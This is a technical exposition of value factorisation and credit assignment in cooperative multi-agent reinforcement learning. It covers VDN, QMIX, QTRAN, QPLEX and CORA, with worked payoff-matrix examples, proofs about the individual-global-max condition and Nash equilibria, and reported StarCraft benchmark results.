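The VDN row comes from a formula that Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived by treating the fit as a least-squares problem. Let $y(s,a)$ be the Q-learning target, which in a one-shot game is just the payoff, and let $D$ be the distribution of joint actions in the training data. If every agent observes the full state, the best-fitting individual values are

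$$Q_i(s,a^i) = \mathbb{E}_{a^{-i} \sim D}\left[y(s, a^i, a^{-i})\right] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\left[y(s,a)\right] + w_i(s).$$

The first term is the average target for agent $i$'s action, taken over the other agents' actions in the data. The second is a baseline that is the same for every agent. The terms $w_i(s)$ are arbitrary numbers that sum to zero over the agents and don't affect which action has the highest value for each agent. In the penalty game with the probabilities above, action 1 gets −2 − ½(−4) = 0 and the other actions get −6 + 2 = −4.

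Wang and colleagues call this implicit counterfactual credit assignment because it compares an action with an average, much as COMA does. The factor $(n-1)/n$ makes the individual values add up to the correct total. If every joint action gives a reward of 1, each agent receives $1/n$, whereas COMA gives each agent 0. A constant difference like this doesn't affect a policy gradient, but it matters in Q-learning, which uses the sum of the individual values to compute its next targets.

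The averages are taken over the data, so the credit depends on the policies that generated the data. If both agents play action 1 with probability $p$ in the data, action 1's credit is higher by $32p - 12$.

| Probability of action 1 in the data | Value of action 1 | Value of actions 2 and 3 | Payoff of the greedy joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −10.44 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 1/3 | −3.11 | −1.78 | 0 |
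| 1/2 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 3.96 | −14.44 | 8 |

The payoffs are the same in every row, but the preferred action changes when $p$ passes 3/8, which is also the threshold between the two kinds of deterministic equilibrium. Collecting new data with the current policy can make the result self-confirming, because action 1 looks best in data from agents that mostly play it and worst in data from agents that mostly avoid it.

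Wang and colleagues prove that when agents mostly follow their current preferences and rarely explore, at least one stable set of values yields the optimal policy. The first row of the table shows that a poor stable set can also exist. Wang and colleagues also construct a game with two states and two agents in which data from uniformly random behaviour makes the values grow without limit from any starting point if the discount factor exceeds 0.8.

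The closed form requires that the agents chose their actions independently during data collection and that every joint action had positive probability. A replay buffer usually violates the first condition. For example, half the data may come from a period when both agents favoured action 1 and half from a period when neither did. Their actions are then correlated in the combined data, even though the agents acted independently within each period. In that case, the formula is only a guide to what the networks learn.

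### Noise grows with the team

Consider a team of $n$ agents that each choose, with equal probability, between a useful action that adds 1 to the shared reward and a useless one that adds 0. An agent's own choice changes the reward by 1, but the shared advantage also depends on the random choices of the other $n - 1$ agents. If each policy's single parameter is the log-odds of the useful action, the true gradient is 0.25 for every agent. A one-sample estimate using the shared advantage has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/4$, which is 0.75 for 10 agents and 2.5, or ten times the gradient, for 101. With the counterfactual baseline, the estimate is always exactly 0.25.

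Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a general bound. They compare an estimate that uses the joint action value with one that uses the agent's own value $Q^i$, which already averages over the teammates. Assuming exact critics, the extra variance is at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $B_i$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi^i$ and $\epsilon$ is the most that any agent's action can differ in value from that agent's counterfactual baseline. The coin example reaches the bound exactly, with $\epsilon = B_i = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 0$. For COMA the corresponding bound has no factor of $n-1$.

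COMA's baseline removes what teammates contribute on their own, but it can't remove the effect of their actions on the value of agent $i$'s action. That effect dominates in the penalty game. With the same kind of parameter, agent 1's gradient estimates from the four possible samples are 6, −4, 4 and −2 under the shared advantage, with a variance of 17. Under COMA they are 5, −3, 5 and −3, with a variance of 16.

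The agent's own exploration adds noise too. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate, which gives rare actions more weight than COMA does. In their example, an agent picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and leaves a variance of 1,015, while the optimal baseline is about 43.7 and leaves 673. When they added a practical version to MAPPO, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two-thirds on one StarCraft map, but by about 9% on a simulated running robot controlled by six agents.

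### Credit for groups of agents

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, assign credit using groups of agents, or coalitions. Their method, CORA, estimates the advantage $A_C$ of each coalition $C$ when its members take the sampled actions and everyone else follows the current policy. It then looks for individual credits $A_i$ that satisfy

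$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i = A_\pi(s,a), \qquad \sum_{i \in C} A_i \ge A_C - \epsilon \quad \text{for every coalition } C,$$

with the slack $\epsilon$ as small as possible and a small penalty on uneven credits.

Suppose only agent 1 plays action 1 in the penalty game. The team's advantage is −8, while the agents' individual advantages are +2 and −2. The smallest feasible slack is 4, which gives agent 1 a credit of −2 and agent 2 a credit of −6. The shared advantage would give each agent −8. If the agents split the credit evenly when they act alike, the average credits are still +2 and −2, but the variance of the gradient estimate falls from 17 to 4. So CORA makes learning much less noisy in this game without changing its average direction.

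Ji and colleagues report that CORA had higher win rates and learned faster than MAPPO and HAPPO on all five StarCraft maps, with eight runs each. CORA also did best on four of five simulated robot tasks, and HAPPO was slightly ahead on the other. The number of coalitions doubles with every added agent, and most of these tests sampled about half of the coalitions. The amount of computation therefore remains a concern for large teams, although smaller samples also gave competitive results in a five-agent game.

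*COSAC* (2026) estimates credit without a critic in teams that act in sequence, such as pipelines of language models, where training one may be impractical. It fits an additive model of the reward and samples how later agents would have continued after a different action. An agent's credit then includes its effect on later agents, and estimating it requires no additional reward evaluations.

### What QMIX, MAPPO and HAPPO assume

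QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a never-decreasing function, and assumes that splitting the joint value this way is good enough to identify a good joint action. This assumption fails in the penalty game, because agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does.

MAPPO gives every agent the same advantage estimate and relies on averaging many samples to separate their contributions. In the penalty game, the gradient is 1 and a single estimate of it has a variance of 17, so the average of 17 independent samples still has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gradient. With 1,700 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.1.

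HAPPO makes each agent's credit conditional on the agents that have already updated. Zhong and colleagues show that the joint advantage is a sum of such conditional terms, whatever the form of the joint value. Suppose agent 1 updates first and raises its probability of action 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. HAPPO then gives more weight to the samples in which agent 1 played action 1, so the average lead of agent 2's action 1 over its other actions grows from 4 to 12. In a simultaneous update, agent 2 would still use the lead of 4, which is based on agent 1's old policy.

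## QMIX: combining individual values with a monotonic function

VDN adds up the agents' individual values, so when one agent switches actions, the joint value changes by the same amount whatever its teammates do. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that can be nonlinear but never decreases when an agent's value rises, so the amount can depend on what the teammates do. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the method in more detail than the 2018 paper that introduced it.

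### From individual values to a joint value

Agents often see only part of the state, so agent $i$'s network takes the agent's history $\tau^i$ of observations and actions as input. It outputs a value $Q_i(\tau^i, a^i)$ for each of the agent's actions. VDN adds these values to form the joint value $Q_{tot}$. Each term depends on only one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every agent picks its highest-valued action. Training fits only this sum, so the individual values need not be expected returns, as Sunehag and colleagues point out.

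QMIX puts the individual values $q = (Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$ through a small mixing network with one hidden layer:

$$Q_{tot}(\tau, a, s) = w_2(s)^\top\, \text{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\, q + b_1(s)\big) + b_2(s), \qquad W_1(s) \ge 0,\ w_2(s) \ge 0.$$

ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps a negative number $x$ to $e^x - 1$, so it always increases. Since all the weights are non-negative, $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \ge 0$ for every agent. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ may have either sign.

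The mixing network's weights and biases come from hypernetworks, which take the global state $s$ as input and output the parameters of another network. An absolute value function makes the weights non-negative. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be too restrictive, because the joint value could then never fall when a state feature rose. In a battle, for example, the joint value could not fall when the number of surviving enemies rose.

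### One acting step and one training step

To act, each agent feeds its latest observation and previous action into its own recurrent network and takes the action with the highest value. During training, it instead picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$, which Rashid and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. Agents don't need the mixing network or the global state to act.

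A training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of episodes from the replay buffer. In the StarCraft experiments this was 32 of the latest 5,000 episodes.
2. For each time step, compute the individual values of the actions the agents actually took, and mix them into $Q_{tot}$.
3. For the following time step, find each agent's highest individual value, mix these values, multiply by $\gamma$ and add the reward. This gives the target $y$.
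4. Adjust all the networks together to reduce the squared error.

The loss over the batch is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum \big(y - Q_{tot}(\tau, a, s; \theta)\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{tot}(\tau', a', s'; \theta^-).$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the agent networks and hypernetworks, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of them, used by the target network. Rashid and colleagues refreshed the copy every 200 episodes so that the targets did not shift with every update.

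Step 3 finds the maximum over all joint actions without listing them, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

The error reaches agent $i$'s network multiplied by $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$. This factor is always 1 in VDN, but in QMIX it varies with the state and the teammates' values, so the same error can change one agent's values a lot and another's hardly at all.

### The individual-global-max condition

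The shortcut in step 3 is valid only if the agents' separate choices maximise the joint value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement the individual-global-max condition, or IGM:

$$\arg\max_a Q_{tot}(\tau, a) = \arg\max_{a^1} Q_1(\tau^1, a^1) \times \dots \times \arg\max_{a^n} Q_n(\tau^n, a^n).$$

If several actions tie, each arg max is a set. The condition then means that the best joint actions are exactly the combinations of individually best actions.

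Monotonicity guarantees that the greedy joint action is a best one. Let $\bar a^i$ be an action with the highest $Q_i$, and start from any joint action $a$. Replacing $a^1$ with $\bar a^1$ raises the first input of the mixing function or leaves it unchanged, and does not affect the other inputs, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. Replacing the other agents' actions one at a time gives

$$Q_{tot}(\tau, a) \le Q_{tot}(\tau, \bar a).$$

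If the function is strictly increasing, switching any agent from a worse action to its individually best one raises $Q_{tot}$, so only greedy joint actions maximise $Q_{tot}$ and IGM holds in full. QMIX's weights can be zero, so other joint actions may tie with the greedy one. If all the weights are zero, every joint action has the same value. The greedy joint action is still a maximiser, which is enough for acting and training.

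### What a monotonic function can represent

Suppose two agents choose between actions A and B, and the team receives 0 if both choose A, 1 if exactly one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. A sum of the agents' individual values cannot represent these payoffs, because agent 1's switch from A to B would have to add the same amount whatever agent 2 plays. Here it adds 1 if agent 2 plays A and 7 if agent 2 plays B.

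QMIX needs only one hidden unit. Let each agent's value be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let

$$Q_{tot} = 1 + \text{ELU}\big(7Q_1 + 7Q_2 - 7\big).$$

This gives 0.001 if both choose A, 1 if one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. More training or a wider hidden layer can remove the remaining error of 0.001.

If the payoff for both agents choosing A rises from 0 to 2, agent 1 does better with A when agent 2 plays A, and better with B when agent 2 plays B. No monotonic function can represent these payoffs. If $Q_1(A) \le Q_1(B)$, a monotonic function cannot give both playing A a higher value than agent 1 alone switching to B, but the payoffs are 2 and 1. If $Q_1(A) > Q_1(B)$, it cannot give both playing B a higher value than agent 1 alone switching to A, but the payoffs are 8 and 1.

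IGM still holds for this table if both agents give B the higher value, because both choosing B is the only best joint action. Monotonicity is therefore sufficient for IGM but not necessary. Monotonicity requires each agent to have a ranking of all its actions that holds whatever its teammates do at that moment, while IGM constrains only the best joint actions.

The warehouse robots also fail the stricter test. If both robots act optimally from the next step on, lifting together is worth 10, one robot lifting alone is worth 7 and waiting together is worth 8, so lifting is better for each robot only if the other lifts too. Dependence across time steps is not a problem for QMIX, because its mixing weights can differ from state to state.

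The standard mixing network, which has a single hidden layer of ELU units, also cannot approximate every monotonic function, although Rashid and colleagues state that a wide enough mixing network can. The slope of ELU never decreases, so with non-negative weights a rise in one agent's value can never reduce the effect of another's. Suppose either of two agents can do most of a job alone by choosing action B, so the payoff is 0 if neither chooses B, 7 if one does and 8 if both do. These payoffs are monotonic because B is always better, but the second B adds only 1 after the first adds 7. No number of ELU units can represent this, and the closest fit is the same as VDN's. An activation function such as tanh, whose slope can fall, removes this obstacle. Rashid and colleagues tried tanh in StarCraft and saw at most small gains in learning speed.

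The following table gives the fits with the lowest squared error when all four joint actions are equally common in the data. The payoffs are in the order AA, AB, BA, BB.

| Payoffs | VDN | QMIX with ELU | Can IGM hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 8 | −1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 6.5 | exact | yes |
| 2, 1, 1, 8 | 0, 3, 3, 6 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 8 | yes |
| 0, 7, 7, 8 | 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | yes |
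| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 1, 0.33, 0.33 or its mirror image | no |

In the second row, QMIX gets three payoffs wrong but the maximum right. The maximum matters most because it is the only fitted value used in the targets for earlier time steps.

### The XOR table

The last row is the XOR game from *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022). The team receives 1 if the agents choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one, so the two optima are AB and BA.

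Fu and colleagues prove that no method that satisfies IGM can represent this table. If either agent values one action above the other, that action must appear in every best joint action, but each agent plays A in one optimum and B in the other. If both agents are indifferent, IGM makes all four joint actions equally good, although two are worth 0. When Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and a more flexible method, QPLEX, to the table with six random seeds, none reached zero error.

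The proof depends on an exact tie between the optimal joint actions. If one of them had a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, the table would satisfy IGM but still not be monotonic. One-shot matrix games with a single best joint action always satisfy IGM. Son and colleagues write that all one-shot matrix games do, but the XOR game is a counterexample.

QMIX can still choose a good joint action when it cannot represent the payoff table. Its closest fit to the XOR game gives one of the two optimal joint actions the highest value, and the team needs only one. The joint action QMIX learns to choose also depends on the training data.

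### The original experiments

In 2018, Rashid and colleagues designed a two-step game to show how summing individual values limits VDN. Agent 1's first action selects the game for the second step. Action A leads to a game where the payoff is always 7, and action B leads to one with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8. The agents acted at random for 5,000 episodes so that both VDN and QMIX were trained on every outcome.

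| Learned value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| First step, agent 1 chooses A | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step, agent 1 chooses B | 6.35 | 7.92 |
| Second game, both choose B | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN underestimated the payoff of 8, so agent 1 chose the safe game and the team earned 7. QMIX earned 8, and in this game the improvement came from its nonlinear mixing. A version of QMIX with linear mixing earned 7 even though its weights depended on the state, while a nonlinear version with fixed weights earned 8.

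The 2018 paper also reports tests of QMIX in StarCraft II, on six maps where two identical armies fight. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings, and the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. The shared reward was the damage dealt plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, rescaled to a maximum of 20. The researchers trained each method 20 times and tested it in 20 battles after every 100 training episodes.

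Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. QMIX matched VDN on the map with eight Marines per side and had the highest win rate on the others. Its lead was largest on the two maps with the biggest mixed armies, where VDN did worse than a simple script that always attacks the nearest enemy. The script won 45% and 70% of the battles on those maps. QMIX's agents learned to block the enemy's melee units (Zealots) with their own while their ranged units (Stalkers) fired from a safe distance.

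The 2020 paper expanded this into a benchmark of 14 scenarios, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, with a stronger opponent. These are some of the median win rates at the end of training, in per cent, with averages over all 14 scenarios:

| Scenario | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 |
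| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of 14 scenarios | 31.4 | 17.5 | 53.4 | 65.3 |

QMIX substantially outperforms VDN, but nonlinear mixing, the advantage suggested by the two-step game, is not the main reason. Rashid and colleagues plotted the mixing functions learned in two scenarios and found them almost linear at nearly every time step. They also compared QMIX with two linear versions in three scenarios. The version with one linear mixing layer did worse than QMIX in two of the scenarios. The version with two linear layers, which can represent exactly the same functions, recovered most of the difference.

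The extra layer therefore helped mainly by making the network easier to train. Giving the mixing network access to the state also mattered a lot. The StarCraft results are good evidence that QMIX works in practice, but weak evidence that nonlinear mixing captures interactions that a weighted sum would miss.

### QTRAN and QPLEX

Two later methods aim to represent every value function that satisfies IGM, including non-monotonic ones such as the penalty game.

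QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value $Q(\tau, a)$ and, alongside it, individual values whose sum has the same best joint action. Son and colleagues prove that IGM holds if

$$\sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(\tau^i, a^i) + V(\tau) - Q(\tau, a) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } a = \bar a, \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar a$ is the greedy joint action and $V$ is a learned correction for what the agents cannot observe. The sum must match the joint value at the greedy joint action and may overestimate it elsewhere. Since $\bar a$ maximises the sum, and the sum plus $V$ is never below $Q$, no joint action can have a higher $Q$ than $\bar a$.

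In the penalty game, agent 1 learned the values 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25 for its three actions under QTRAN, and agent 2 learned 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. The values sum to 8 if both agents play action 1. If only agent 1 plays it, the sum is about 6.13, which is far above the true payoff of −12 but still below 8. The agents therefore chose the optimum, whereas VDN and QMIX chose joint actions worth 0 on the same data. Son and colleagues also tested 310 random three-by-three games. QTRAN found the best joint action in all of them, while VDN and QMIX both did worse than QTRAN in 177.

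The drawback is that QTRAN encourages the condition through penalties in the loss instead of building it into the network. It adds two penalties to the usual Q-learning loss, one for any mismatch at the greedy joint action and one for any underestimate elsewhere. While these penalties are above zero, the greedy joint action may not maximise $Q$, and training then uses wrong targets.

Son and colleagues saw such difficulties in a hunting game where four predators earned 1 for catching prey together and lost 1.5 if one caught it alone. VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey, and basic QTRAN never reached a positive score. A QTRAN variant with a stricter condition kept improving over ten million steps. In StarCraft, Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning on relatively easy maps.

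Amato cautions that the proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every function that does. Son and colleagues do prove a partial converse. If individual values satisfy IGM for some $Q$, multiplying them by a small enough positive number makes them meet the condition above. This shows that suitable values exist, but not that training with penalties will find them.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, build IGM into the network itself. Write $V_i$ for agent $i$'s highest individual value and $A_i = Q_i - V_i$ for the shortfall of an action from it, which is never positive. Leaving out a positive rescaling that depends on the joint history, the joint value is

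$$Q_{tot}(\tau, a) = \sum_{i=1}^n V_i + \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i(\tau, a)\, A_i(\tau^i, a^i), \qquad \lambda_i(\tau, a) > 0.$$

If every agent plays its best action, all the shortfalls are zero. Any other joint action has a lower value because at least one shortfall is negative and its weight is positive. The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the joint action, unlike QMIX's mixing weights, so the ranking of an agent's other actions can vary with what its teammates do.

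This method can fit the payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8 exactly, although no monotonic function can. Let $V_1 + V_2 = 8$, and let action A have a shortfall of −1 for each agent. If only one agent plays A, a weight of 7 gives 8 − 7 = 1. If both do, weights of 3 each give 8 − 6 = 2.

In the penalty game, Wang and colleagues reported learned values within 0.2 of every payoff. They also returned to the two-state game in which linear factorisation can make the values grow without limit. On uniformly random data, the values diverged for QMIX and VDN but converged for QPLEX and QTRAN.

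This flexibility makes the weights harder to learn, since they must capture how the joint value varies over an exponentially large set of joint actions. Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every IGM-consistent function if its networks are large enough. Larger weight networks fit a harder version of the penalty game faster but were difficult to train on complex tasks. For StarCraft, where QPLEX outperformed QMIX on average, Wang and colleagues used a small weight network, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

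## When QMIX's chosen joint action is a Nash equilibrium

VDN and QMIX let every agent pick the action with its own highest learned value. Whether this greedy joint action is a Nash equilibrium depends on the data used to learn those values. If the agents acted uniformly at random, the greedy joint action can be one where every agent would gain by changing its action alone. If they mostly took their current greedy actions and explored only a little, a joint action can stay greedy only if no agent can increase the shared reward by changing its action alone.

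### Uniform data

Suppose agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 chooses a column, and the team receives this payoff:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | −20 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 |

If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, VDN ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff. Row 1 averages −5 and row 2 averages 2.5, and column 1 averages 5 and column 2 averages −7.5. The greedy joint action is therefore row 2, column 1, which has a payoff of 0. Agent 1 could raise the payoff to 10 by switching rows, and agent 2 could raise it to 5 by switching columns, so this joint action is not a Nash equilibrium.

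A monotonic function can fit the table better than a sum, but it leads to the same joint action. There are four ways to rank the two rows and the two columns, and each ranking has its own best fit.

| Greedy joint action | Payoff | Lowest squared error of a monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2, column 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Row 1, column 1 | 10 | 312.5 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 5 | 450 |
| Row 1, column 2 | −20 | 518.75 |

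The best fit gives −20 to row 1, column 2 and 5 to the other three cells. In column 2, the fitted value is higher for row 2 than for row 1, so agent 1 must value row 2 more under monotonic mixing. In row 1, the fitted value is higher for column 1 than for column 2, so agent 2 must value column 1 more. Any monotonic mixing function that comes close to this fit therefore selects row 2, column 1, even though three cells tie in the best fit.

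QMIX's standard mixing network cannot represent the three-way tie, because with its ELU units, raising one agent's value never reduces the effect of another's. Its best fit is the same as VDN's, with a squared error of 306.25. Selecting the optimum would require a squared error of 312.5, which is only slightly higher.

The error also spreads to earlier states. VDN assigns the greedy joint action a value of 8.75 and the best monotonic fit assigns it 5, but the team receives 0 for playing that action. Q-learning would use the inflated value in its targets, so the team might give up a safe payoff of 4 to enter this game.

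### Nearly greedy data

Now suppose the data come from a team that mostly plays one joint action $g$. Each agent $i$ plays $g^i$, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it picks one of its $k$ actions uniformly at random, independently of the others. Under independent exploration, the closed form that Wang and colleagues derived for VDN applies. Let $y(a)$ be the target for joint action $a$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the teammates almost always play $g^{-i}$, and the formula becomes

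$$Q_i(a^i) \to y(a^i, g^{-i}) - \frac{n-1}{n}\, y(g),$$

leaving out the arbitrary constants that cancel in the sum. If all agents play $g$, their values add up to $n\,y(g) - (n-1)\,y(g) = y(g)$. If only agent $i$ deviates, they add up to $y(a^i, g^{-i})$. The fit is therefore exact on $g$ and on every unilateral deviation from it, however badly it fits joint actions in which two or more agents deviate. The gap between two of an agent's values is

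$$Q_i(a^i) - Q_i(g^i) \to y(a^i, g^{-i}) - y(g).$$

So $g^i$ stays agent $i$'s best action only if no deviation by agent $i$ beats $g$.

The same holds for QMIX. In the data, $g$ has a probability close to 1, each unilateral deviation has a probability of about $\epsilon/k$, and joint actions with two or more deviating agents have a combined probability of order $\epsilon^2$. A sum of individual values can fit $g$ and the unilateral deviations exactly, so its average squared error is of order $\epsilon^2$. QMIX can also represent sums, so the error of its best fit is no larger. An error of fixed size $d$ on one unilateral deviation would add about $d^2\epsilon/k$ to the average, which exceeds that bound once $\epsilon$ is small enough. QMIX's errors on $g$ and on the unilateral deviations must therefore go to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

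If a deviation by agent $i$ earns more than $g$, the joint value must rise when agent $i$ switches. Because QMIX's joint value is monotonic in each agent's individual value, this is possible only if the new action has a higher individual value than $g^i$, so $g$ is no longer greedy. If every deviation by a single agent earns less than $g$, then $g^i$ has the highest individual value for each agent $i$, and $g$ stays greedy.

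A joint action $g$ is self-consistent if fitting QMIX to the data $g$ generates makes $g$ the greedy joint action again. When the exploration rate $\epsilon$ is small, every strict deterministic equilibrium is self-consistent, and no joint action outside the set of equilibria is. A weak equilibrium, where some agent could switch actions without changing the return, may or may not be self-consistent, because the rare samples in which several agents deviate at once break the tie.

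In the two-by-two game, we can work out the self-consistent choices for every exploration rate $\epsilon$. Under independent exploration, each agent's greedy action in VDN is its best response to how its teammates behaved in the data. Row 1's expected reward minus row 2's is $35p - 25$, where $p$ is the probability of column 1. Column 1's expected reward minus column 2's is $35r - 5$, where $r$ is the probability of row 1. Each agent takes its greedy action with probability $1 - \epsilon/2$.

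| Exploration rate | Self-consistent joint actions under VDN | Payoff | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Row 1, column 1 | 10 | yes |
| | Row 2, column 2 | 5 | yes |
| Between 2/7 and 4/7 | Row 1, column 1 | 10 | yes |
| Above 4/7 | Row 2, column 1 | 0 | no |

If $\epsilon$ falls slowly from 1 and the data stay fresh, VDN first chooses row 2, column 1. It switches to the optimum when $\epsilon$ falls below 4/7 and keeps choosing it from then on.

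Self-consistency identifies where learning can settle but doesn't guarantee that it will. If $\epsilon$ is already close to 0 and the greedy joint action is row 2, column 1, each agent would gain by switching alone. If both switch at once, they reach row 1, column 2, worth −20, where each would again gain by switching alone. A learner that refits its values completely to fresh data would alternate between these two cells forever. Gradual updates can break the cycle by letting one agent switch before the other.

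### The penalty game

The penalty game gives a reward of 8 if both agents choose action 1, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. On uniform data, VDN has each agent choose action 2 or 3, which is a Nash equilibrium but earns 0 instead of 8. Lowering the exploration rate $\epsilon$ does not help. An agent whose greedy action is 2 or 3 plays action 1 with probability $\epsilon/3$, and this probability would have to exceed 3/8 to make action 1 attractive to the other agent. VDN would also stay at the optimum for any $\epsilon$ below 15/16 if it started there, but under uniform play the probability of action 1 is only 1/3, which is below 3/8.

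The best monotonic fit to uniform data has its maximum at the optimal joint action. It assigns 8 to the optimum and −6 to everything else, with a squared error of 8 × 36 = 288. If both agents rank action 1 last, the best fit assigns −8 to the five cells that involve action 1 and 0 to the other four, for an error of 256 + 64 = 320. The remaining rankings also have errors above 288. Trained QMIX networks nevertheless chose joint actions worth 0 in Son and colleagues' tests, probably because gradient training stopped at a ranking with a higher error.

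When trained on nearly greedy data, QMIX stays at whichever kind of deterministic equilibrium it has reached. If both agents play action 1, any deviation lowers the payoff by 20. If neither agent plays action 1, switching to it alone lowers the payoff by 12, and switching between actions 2 and 3 changes nothing. The greedy choice can therefore move among the four joint actions worth 0, but not towards action 1.

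Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained QMIX with mostly greedy exploration on a version of this game with a prize of 12. QMIX settled on joint actions worth 0. It learned the values of those actions and of unilateral deviations from them almost exactly, but it assigned −12 to the optimum, 24 below its true payoff. The derivation predicts this pattern, because the agents can get from those joint actions to the optimum only if both deviate at once.

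### The conditions behind the result

The derivation assumes independent exploration, fresh data, exact fitting and correct targets.

Suppose instead that the whole team explores together, so that a uniformly random joint action occasionally replaces $g$. Joint deviations are then as common as deviations by one agent, and the fit has to compromise between them. At the optimum of the two-by-two game, VDN now values row 2 above row 1 by 5/3, although switching rows alone would lower the payoff by 10. The team moves to row 2, column 1 and stays there. It also moves there from the equilibrium worth 5, and the best monotonic fit behaves the same way. Under this kind of exploration, neither equilibrium is self-consistent, but row 2, column 1 is, even though either agent would do better to leave it.

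**Fresh data.** A replay buffer can produce the same mixture if part of it dates from an early random phase and the rest repeats $g$. Joint deviations are then as common as unilateral ones. The result holds only once the old random data are rare compared with the agents' current unilateral deviations.

In one game from Hu and colleagues' experiments, QMIX chose a Nash equilibrium without fitting the payoffs exactly. The chosen joint action and all four unilateral deviations from it were worth 10, but QMIX estimated two of the deviations at 4.1 and the other two at 5.6.

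**Correct targets.** In a game with many states, the targets depend on the learned values. If learning has settled, with nearly greedy data in every state, the highest joint value in the next state is the value of its greedy joint action, where the fit is exact. The target for a joint action $a$ is therefore $Q_g(s,a)$, its value if the team plays $a$ once and follows $g$ afterwards. The policy $g$ stays greedy only if no agent has an action with $Q_g(s, a^i, g^{-i}) > V_g(s)$ in any state, which is the one-step test for a Nash equilibrium in a Markov game. The warehouse robots can therefore settle on always lifting, worth 10, or on always waiting, worth 0. Before learning settles, the targets reflect older greedy choices, and the result does not guarantee that the chosen joint action is a Nash equilibrium.

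### QMIX as an operator

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes an idealised QMIX as an operator that computes the Q-learning targets and then replaces them with the closest monotonic function, weighting every joint action equally. Real QMIX weights joint actions by how often they appear in the replay buffer, which the analysis leaves out for simplicity.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because its operator is a contraction. Each application brings any two value functions closer together, so there is only one fixed point. Rashid and colleagues use the XOR game with one agent's actions swapped to show that QMIX's operator is not a contraction. Two different monotonic functions fit that game equally well. Both lead to an optimal joint action, so QMIX still chooses correctly in this game without this guarantee of convergence.

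They also argue that QMIX can undervalue the optimum, and illustrate this with the penalty game. Their fit, which assigns −12 to the optimum, is not the closest monotonic function. Its squared error is 400, and the minimum is 288. The claim is correct, though, as shown by an example in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The example changes the penalty game so that the team receives 3 if both agents choose action 2 and 5 if both choose action 3. The closest monotonic function now has an error of 326 and assigns −8 to the optimum, while the closest one that selects the optimum has an error of 410. QMIX therefore chooses a joint action worth 5 instead of 8, but this joint action is a strict Nash equilibrium.

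Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, studied a game with a much less conspicuous optimum:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Action 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On uniform data, QMIX learned a value of 11.87 for both agents choosing action 3 and 6.08 for the optimum. It therefore chooses action 3 for both agents, which is a weak equilibrium with a reward of 10. Mahajan and colleagues prove that QMIX misses the optimum on uniform data in a family of such games. With two agents and three actions, the optimum can be worth up to 50% more than the alternative.

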